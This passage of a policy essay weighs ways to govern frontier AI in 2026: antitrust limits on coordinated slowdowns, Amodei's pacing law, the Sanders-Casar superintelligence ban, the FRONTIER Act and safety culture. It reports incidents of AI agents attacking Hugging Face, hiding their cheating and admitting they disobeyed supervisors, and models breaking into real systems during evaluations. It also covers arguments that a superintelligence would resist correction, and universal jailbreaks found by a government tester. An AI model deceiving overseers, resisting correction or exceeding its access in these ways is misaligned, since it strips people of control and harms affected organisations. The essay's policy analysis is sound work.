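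- Each company decides for itself whether to pause. There is no agreement, so there is little legal risk.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's products.
- The companies sign a formal pact. A court might well treat this as illegal per se.

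Pausing alone is the legally safest design but also the least useful, because the company mostly just falls behind its competitors. A pact works better if it includes firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, but those terms would also help a plaintiff prove that competitors made an illegal agreement. The companies could then owe triple damages. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to. A lawsuit from the third quarter of 2026 already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow down, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

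Rivals face less legal risk when they share information about dangers than when they discuss release dates, spending on training or the pace of development. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the same reasoning could cover flaws in models, incident reports and methods of defence.

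AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials have shown little enthusiasm for the idea. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was friendlier and said that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

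Antitrust specialists mostly agree with the officials. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of a group of them in November. Most opposed an exemption, and one noted that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competition. The most common position was that the agencies should explain what existing law allows. Companies now have little guidance because the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* found no replacement by mid-2026.

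Congress could remove most of the difficulty by requiring developers to stop when their models crossed certain thresholds. Felstead points out that developers would then be obeying the law by stopping, which nobody could plausibly call a conspiracy.

### A law in five parts

In November Amodei outlined a law of this kind. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) summarises its five principles:

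- Developers must assess the risks of an advanced model before they train it or use it inside the company.
- Independent testers must examine models, and the government can block any that it judges unsafe.
- Frontier developers must admit embedded evaluators with employee-like access.
- Developers must wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before they use a powerful new model to help build more advanced ones.
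- Developers must meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

Most of these build on proposals that Amodei made in June or September. The waiting period is more unusual. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares it to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reactor from running away. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it influenced the next one, and a qualified agency could extend it.

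If AI became so good at research that each model could build its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would still limit a developer to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself, with an exception for safety research, would allow 26. A longer wait would therefore be a real barrier to a sudden runaway, but each new model might still be far more capable than the last, and older models could go on helping with research during the wait. Much would depend on how the law defined a new model, since a narrow definition might let a developer avoid the wait by releasing a series of small updates.

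### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic, the company asking everyone to slow down, is one of the leaders, and an equal slowdown would keep it there. Karpf (2026) made this complaint in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, where he judged that Anthropic was winning the race and noted that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in November. Amodei's own argument gives critics some support, since he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, shares Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture and complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch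 it off.

Amodei replies partly by pointing to Anthropic's record, saying that the company has often given up revenue, or a large part of its lead, to stay true to its mission. He calls the six-week training delay "very substantial" because the top American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing even when that hurts the company.

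The proposal itself is better evidence, because anyone can read it. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. He also says that obeying it should not protect a company from liability, which answers Sacks's objection about product liability. A company that wanted protection would probably ask for a federal law that replaced stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits.

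Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer. In June, Amodei had proposed letting the government block a model only because of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. These limits are sensible, but how well they worked would depend on the agency that applied them.

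Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Until a law like the one he proposes exists, Anthropic would make that judgment about its own main product, with its shareholders' money at stake.

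## The view that the most powerful systems should not be built

Supporters of a ban think Anthropic places the burden of proof on the wrong side. They believe developers shouldn't build AI that far exceeds human abilities until researchers know how to control it and the public has agreed to the risk.

### The argument for stopping

The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can yet reliably control AI systems that are more capable than people.
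2. A failure of control could be irreversible, and could even cause human extinction.
3. The people exposed to this danger, which means everyone, have not consented to it.
4. Leaders may expose others to such a danger only if they can control it and those people have accepted it.

It follows that a responsible leader doesn't build these systems until both control and consent exist.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the claims about control in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Companies train a model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until it behaves well on the training tasks. Nobody writes the model's goals into it, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which shaped people to seek out energy-rich food, yet people invented sweeteners with almost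 no energy in them. They argue that a superintelligence whose goals differed from the intended ones would have reasons to resist correction and take resources that people need, and that it would be better than people at achieving its goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers can't rely on their usual trial and error to correct an AI's goals. A weak model with the wrong goals can't do much damage, they argue, but people would get no second try if a model strong enough to take over had them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes their conclusion that building superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" leads to human extinction.

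The accidents of 2026 support part of this view. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* adds that Anthropic's models got into the real systems of three organisations during outside evaluations, and that a Meta model hacked another company. So developers can't always control even the models they have now. But these incidents fall far short of showing that extinction is nearly certain. The Meta case, for example, began with a misconfigured test, an ordinary mistake that a company can fix.

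But the argument doesn't depend on that much certainty. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, a risk no regulator would accept when licensing a power station.

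The premise about consent is harder to define. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, while only 2% think it is advancing too slowly. These people have hardly agreed to a race, but wanting safety rules is different from wanting a ban, and Americans can't consent for everyone else. No technology gets unanimous consent, so the premise has to mean something weaker, such as approval through a fair political process. A few executives couldn't give that approval, but a legislature could, and then only the premises about control would count against building superintelligence.

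### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The 2023 pause letter made a much smaller request. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. According to the terms quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), the pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't agree quickly. The signatories also objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders".

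No lab paused, and Musk launched xAI the same year. The office of Rep. Sherman, a California Democrat who consulted Soares on a bill of his own, concluded that a future pause was unlikely. The letter did not assure a lab willing to pause that its rivals would stop too.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the letter, organised the Statement on Superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists supporters as varied as Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. They called for a prohibition on superintelligence alone, with no fixed end date, until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". These conditions correspond to control and consent in the argument above. Neither has an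 agreed measure, so people could argue for years about whether they had been met.

### What stopping would require

A company that accepts the argument should stop developing such systems and say so publicly, because a secret halt can't reassure rivals or give officials a reason to act. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Sanders told reporters that it is "irresponsible" to let the industry's leaders make their products more advanced if they acknowledge they are losing control. David Sacks gave Amodei much the same advice but would leave the choice to the company. Representative Greg Casar, Sanders's partner on the bill, replies that no other industry works by voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

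Governments would have to ban superintelligence at home, agree a treaty with other countries and find a way to verify compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. The treaty would limit the scale of training and provide for tracking AI chips to catch cheating. Tracking chips makes sense because frontier training needs huge numbers of them and few companies can make the best ones, but it would become less useful as developers learned to train strong models with less computing power.

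### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules.

The sponsors' release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as a system that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or that could destroy or disempower humanity. An earlier summary, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it more broadly, covering systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains. Today's best models arguably meet that earlier definition already. Under either wording, someone must decide which domains count and whose performance sets the standard.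 Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, objects that superintelligence has no technical, scientific or legal definition.

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, about half of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would begin at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and its approval before releasing a system to the public. Because the length of the pause would depend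 on hiring, a president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving jobs empty, or end it early by appointing people who would write weak rules.

A separate part of the bill bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. There are six, including the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
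- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed any one of these traits, even inside a company. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve a company, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

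Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw existing systems. The sponsors' own release supports the objection by stating that AI models can already hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The deception trait may cover even more systems, since almost any chatbot can mislead someone. Supporters could reply that a ban has to take effect before superintelligence appears, and Casar says the bill would not pause all AI. But banning possession of today's leading models is a much bigger step than banning superintelligence, and voters would not learn of it from the bill's name. Congress could fix much of this by specifying how strong each trait must be.

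Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which might attract Republicans. The narrower bill would need careful drafting, because the present bill uses the term once, without defining it.

Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The four premises don't support a permanent ban either, since they justify one only until control and consent exist. Some researchers have resigned over the dangers of AI, while others support the bill while still working at the companies. One of the latter, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

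The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, by Wiblin's count, but overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, the sponsors would need up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

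### "Others will build it anyway"

Thompson argued that this reply is no excuse, but it could still be right about the consequences. A company that stops alone gives up its influence and loses its customers to rivals. If every American company stopped, Chinese developers would keep going. They might reach today's American level in about six to 14 months, based on ChinaTalk's rough estimates of the gap. They would then have nobody to copy, which would slow them but not stop them.

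Several company heads say they would stop or slow down if others did. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had paused too, and in February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. If each company's first choice is for everyone to stop, it only needs proof that the others have stopped, because it has no reason to cheat. If each would most like to be the only one still building, someone also has to punish cheating. Public statements can't show which of these is true, so a government would be wise to plan for the second.

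Governments face the same problem, with no one above them to enforce a deal. Raus expects China to ignore any agreement. If it did, a domestic ban would leave the United States worse defended while companies such as DeepSeek moved ahead. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev despite their hostility. That 1987 treaty let each side inspect the other's sites, and an AI treaty would probably need inspections too. Since Trump's speech at the United Nations, a Chinese official can also argue against a deal by saying that the Americans will build superintelligence anyway.

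Yudkowsky and Soares's more basic answer is that nobody wins this race, because if no developer can control superintelligence, it doesn't matter whether an American or a Chinese company builds it first. Amodei disagrees because he thinks a careless builder is much worse than a careful one. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also counts against stopping alone. If superintelligence kills everyone whoever builds it, an American ban doesn't save Americans unless China stops too. The bill directs the new department to seek international agreements, but its pause would start whether or not one is reached.

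### What delay would cost

Daniel Castro, president of the technology-policy think tank ITIF (2026), argued against the bill, saying that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. After Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban in November, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI research might save his life, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

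Supporters of a ban can say that many medical uses of AI don't require superintelligence, and Casar himself hopes for medical breakthroughs. But this is only a partial answer, because the pause would also hold back new general-purpose models that medical researchers would use, and some patients who might have lived would probably die as a result.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay in building superintelligence would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to as many deaths, on average, as a 0.75-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut that risk from 10% to 9%. A 20-year delay would have to cut the risk by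 15 points, which is impossible if it is only 10% to begin with. If superintelligence would prevent just a tenth of deaths, a 20-year delay would have to cut the risk by only 1.5 points.

This counts only people alive now. Anyone who also cares about future generations has a much stronger reason to wait, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. If only people alive now count, the lives lost by waiting are a weak objection to a delay of a year or two but a serious one to a delay of decades, unless the risk is as high as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

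### How stopping differs from pacing

Amodei's plan differs from a ban mainly in what happens when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous. Under his plan, a developer that has passed the tests and completed the waiting period can build a stronger model. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, think such tests are inadequate because scientists don't know how to determine what dangers a model might pose in future. They warn that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports. Andrew Yoon, of the safety non-profit CivAI, says that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

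Amodei rejects a full pause, but his argument for giving researchers more time with today's models would also support a pause of a year or two. A longer pause is harder to defend on research grounds. If tests can't show that a model is safe, it isn't clear how scientists would ever agree that they had solved the control problem, especially without stronger systems to study. A ban meant to last until they agreed could easily become permanent.

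## The view that elected governments, not companies, should set the limits

The fourth view is that elected governments should choose between a ban, a slowdown and an open race. People who hold it disagree about how dangerous AI is and how strict the limits should be, but they agree that a company can't make itself responsible by announcing its own duties to the public.

### Answering to someone

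People who put others in danger owe them both good intentions and an account of what they are doing. Holding them to account requires someone who can demand information, judge it and impose a penalty. If a company writes its own safety rules, decides whether it has followed them and can change them when they become expensive, it answers to nobody outside the company, even if it behaves well.

On this view, voluntary promises can still have value, because a company can do its duty unsupervised, but the public has no way to hold a company to its promises.

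Karpf applies this to the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September. Amodei modeled them on bank supervisors, who are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators, since Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earned that much from the company's own backers would depend on those backers. If they earned a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk, they would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. Karpf expects the evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts until shortly before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

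Enron is an awkward example for Karpf because federal law already required the company to have an outside audit. The law did little good when Enron chose and paid the auditor and also bought consulting from it. Congress later created a public board to inspect auditors and restricted the consulting they could sell to the companies they audit. A legal mandate is therefore only part of the answer, and it also matters who picks and pays the inspector.

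Amodei's November proposal would legally require evaluators, which partly addresses Karpf's complaint. But Karpf also objects to letting the industry shape its own regulation. He thinks Amodei is sincere but expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, welcomes a slowdown but wants governments to call it, because the public would trust a government decision more than an industry initiative. She thinks a standards body that Demis Hassabis has been developing as a public-private partnership would give companies too much influence over its money and organisation. In her view, companies that profit from a product shouldn't be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts. She argues that governments have the duty of care, and that one failing to act commits a worse offence than a negligent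 company, because citizens elected it to keep them safe.

But elections only partly solve the problem, because American AI can harm people anywhere, including those who can't vote in US elections. Ramos says the US government should protect them too.

### Harms that are already here

Some critics of the companies think talk of extinction leads governments to focus on the wrong problem. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that companies use the promise of artificial general intelligence to shut down other arguments. If machines are about to cure every disease or kill everyone, wages, surveillance and electricity bills look trivial. The institute wants governments to address those issues and the companies' power now.

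The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a related conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to rebuild their work around a new tool. They take accidents and misuse seriously but think fear of superintelligence is a poor basis for drastic policy. They argue that restricting powerful models to a few organisations would concentrate power and make society more fragile. They would rather make society better at withstanding attacks and mistakes.

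Adoption has been fast. In September, an OpenAI executive said that more than a billion people regularly use the company's products (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The executive also said that heavy users produce about seven times as much as occasional ones, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point that having a tool is different from reorganising work around it. But the Hugging Face attack didn't depend on workplaces slowly reorganising. It was both an actual harm and a failure of control, so it doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dispute.

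The evidence that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns is mixed. In November, after months of such talk, voters still passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the main bipartisan safety bill in the House leaves out discrimination and lost jobs, covering only disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property.

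### What governments would need

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, set out a list of duties for governments. They thought present and future harms often have similar causes and remedies, so governments needn't choose between them. By the end of 2026 the United States had only parts of what they asked for:

| What governments need | Position in the United States |
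|---|---|
| Expert staff who can act quickly | A Commerce Department centre tests models, with companies' voluntary cooperation |
| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Required by some state laws, but no federal law written for frontier AI |
| Outside auditors with deep access from the start of development | Mostly voluntary |
| Proof of safety from the developer | No federal requirement |
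| Liability for foreseeable harm | Ordinary liability law, with no special federal rule |
| Power to license or halt development | No federal power designed for it |

Developers would prove safety with a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within set limits. Aviation and medical-device companies already make them. Bengio and colleagues wanted this because tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that a model lacks one. They would also hold developers who release a powerful system liable for foreseeable harm, even if nobody could predict exactly what the system would do.

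The list includes little about public participation. An agency can consult the public before it makes rules, but most people lack the time or knowledge to comment on a technical standard. They can still judge whether the government is doing enough. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as Hendrix reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

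### Testing by public bodies

Britain has built up more expertise of its own than most countries. Its government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute's staff test models, sometimes before release, for dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping with biological weapons, and try to defeat the models' safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute reported finding a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. Finding one took about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

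This evidence shows that safeguards were improving but none was secure, and that a government can hire people able to find these faults. But the institute was set up to test and advise, and its access depends on companies' cooperation. It doesn't license models, so a company that dislikes its findings can release the model anyway.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A bipartisan draft bill in June would have given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is $100 million a year, which would pay for 250 people at the $400,000 each that Karpf mentions and leave nothing for computing. Wiblin suggests putting the centre's funding in a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the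 annual defence bill, because a president would find such a bill hard to veto.

### The FRONTIER Act

The same draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which comes closest to giving the federal government the powers on the list. Its authors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duty, each added to the one before:

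| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Report on each new model and on critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and have a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed assessor for continuing checks |

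A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license the assessors. This official could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which could become a problem as training grows more efficient. Bengio and colleagues estimated that it was becoming 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about a sixteenth as many in three years. Its developer could then build something just as dangerous without falling under the Act.

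An auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, while an assessor judges whether the framework and other precautions are good enough. Fathom, a non-profit that takes no corporate money, developed this model of independent verification. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, gives assessors access to unredacted records, staff and systems. They must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time. If they find an imminent catastrophic risk, they must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

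The company would still choose and pay its assessor, as Enron did its auditor. The bill's requirement that assessors be independent of the AI industry is meant to counter this. Assessors can also lose their licence if a model they verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and the company failed to fix it. That gives them a reason to report problems. But they are immune from most lawsuits over a disaster, so the threat of losing the licence has to provide nearly all the deterrence against careless assessments.

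Their standard is also looser than it sounds, because precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. An assessor who expected $20 billion of benefits could reasonably approve it. Ramos didn't want companies to decide how much risk society accepts, but this bill would give much of that decision to private assessors. Congress could keep more control by setting a maximum probability of disaster, although nobody can yet measure such probabilities well.

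### The power to suspend a model

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs written findings, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only with new findings. The company can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

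The OpenAI agents' escape would probably have counted as a loss of control, which developers would have to report within 72 hours even if it happened during a test. It is less clear whether the Secretary could have suspended the model, because the incident caused little economic damage and the Secretary would have had to find that something far worse was imminent.

The rival AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill covers only systems offered to outside customers, and its definition of an incident excludes structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which happened just before the bill, began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover it.

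### Which elected government?

State legislatures are elected too, and several have moved faster than Congress. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would preempt state law by stopping states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The June draft's broader freeze on state law would have lasted three years, but the July version's preemption has no end date. States could still protect children and enforce general laws.

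The July text's federal duties apply only above 10²⁶ operations, but its preemption clause protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. A smaller developer could therefore escape both the federal duties and new state ones, even if its model posed a catastrophic risk.

The industry's case for one national standard is strongest where state rules conflict. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association gave the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the information they can use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the association's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech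 Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

If Congress passes a weak AI law and bars states from passing stronger ones, states won't be able to make up for it. A Utah bill is an example of what they could lose. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, proposed requiring safety plans and incident reports, and his bill cleared a state House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

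On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would set a federal minimum and leave stronger state laws in place. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the bill would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not signed on, and Trahan may go ahead without him. That would probably lose some Republican support, which a bill needs to reach 60 votes in the Senate.

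### Are governments up to it?

Bengio and colleagues themselves doubted that governments could quickly build the expertise to evaluate AI, which is partly why they put the burden of proof on developers, who know their own systems best. But officials have to recognise a bad safety case, and a company with hundreds of specialists can probably make a bad one look convincing. Governments need enough experts to check the most important claims themselves, even if they leave routine work to outside assessors.

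Slowness is a more serious problem. Trahan and Obernolte turned their June draft into a bill in only seven weeks, which one supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan called "fast for Congress on anything". Representative Suhas Subramanyam then pushed for a committee to take it up in September, as Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). But Trahan was still rewriting the bill in December, and if this Congress doesn't pass it by early January, somebody will have to reintroduce it. None of the three speakers on the panel Keith covered expected a comprehensive law within a year.

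Even after the law passed, the government would have six months to write the rules for licensing assessors, and very large developers could have another year after it licensed the first one. If every step took the full time allowed, the assessments would start at least 18 months after passage. Amodei fears that a swarm of agents could take over the internet sooner. The Secretary could suspend models immediately, but would have to do so without the assessors' reports.

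Bengio and colleagues propose writing rules in advance that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain abilities and relax if progress slows. Congress would then not need to pass a new law for each advance, but it would still have to pass the first one. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that change will take decades, a delay in passing that law matters much less. In the meantime, Congress can make executives testify under oath, which does not require the president's signature. Wiblin would ask them how much computing power they are using for training and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety results.

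The third objection is that officials could misuse the power to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it, so a company could lose 45 days. An administration could threaten a company it disliked with that delay. Anthropic has already clashed with the Pentagon over military use of its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

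House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, Lau and colleagues report. An investigation isn't proof that they did, but an official with this power shouldn't have a financial interest in AI companies or their suppliers.

The bill contains some protection against abuse. The Secretary would have to give reasons and notify Congress within three days, and no official, including the president, could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. That would make improvised restrictions like the export controls of June 2026 harder to impose. Congress could go further by allowing early court review of provisional orders.

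These protections do nothing about a Secretary who refuses to act. Under the bill, the Secretary "may" issue an order, and a president who opposes limits on AI can appoint someone who never will. The bill also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so its limits on companies would not fully apply to the government's own use of their models.

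## How responsibility differs from complying with the law

Even a good AI law leaves many decisions to companies. A developer could meet every legal deadline and still run a reckless test, or learn that it has harmed a stranger and not disclose it because no rule requires it to. Researchers in business ethics, nuclear safety and science policy wrote about this gap between compliance and responsibility before any AI laws existed, and their work helps explain what a company neglects if it only complies.

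### Rules and incentives

In *Managing for Organizational Integrity*, Harvard Business School professor Lynn Sharp Paine (1994) contrasted two ways of preventing misconduct. A compliance strategy aims to stop employees breaking the law. Lawyers usually design it, and it relies on training, audits and punishment. An integrity strategy also takes the law seriously, but it makes managers responsible for ethical behaviour and builds the company's values into its daily work.

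One of Paine's examples was the American retailer Sears. In 1992 customers and officials in more than 40 states accused its car-repair shops of selling people work they didn't need. Sears had given its staff sales quotas and paid them commission, with little guidance on when a repair was necessary. Paine didn't think the company's leaders had set out to cheat anyone. A compliance programme would have forbidden fraud, which was already illegal, and could easily have left the quotas in place.

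An AI company could make the mistake of training every engineer in the reporting rules while promoting whoever releases models fastest. If something then went wrong, a company that only complies with the law would look for the employee who broke a rule and not ask what its own managers did to make the failure likely.

### Safety culture

Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in their 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident. In *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4, 1991), they explained that an organisation has a safety culture if its structure and its people's attitudes make safety "an overriding priority", so that each problem gets as much attention as it deserves.

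The advisers thought good procedures were essential but not enough if people followed them mechanically. An operator can complete a checklist perfectly and still miss a danger it doesn't cover. So staff should ask what could go wrong before they start a task, and stop and think when something unexpected happens. Senior managers should support them by not rewarding high output that compromises safety, and by treating mistakes mainly as something to learn from. The advisers still wanted gross negligence punished, but not in a way that encouraged people to hide errors.

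They also saw it as a good sign when staff reported errors that seemed to have no important consequences. A company that only complies with the law is likely to fall short here, because reporting laws usually apply only after a certain kind of harm has occurred. If it waits for that harm, it loses the chance to learn from the small failures that came first.

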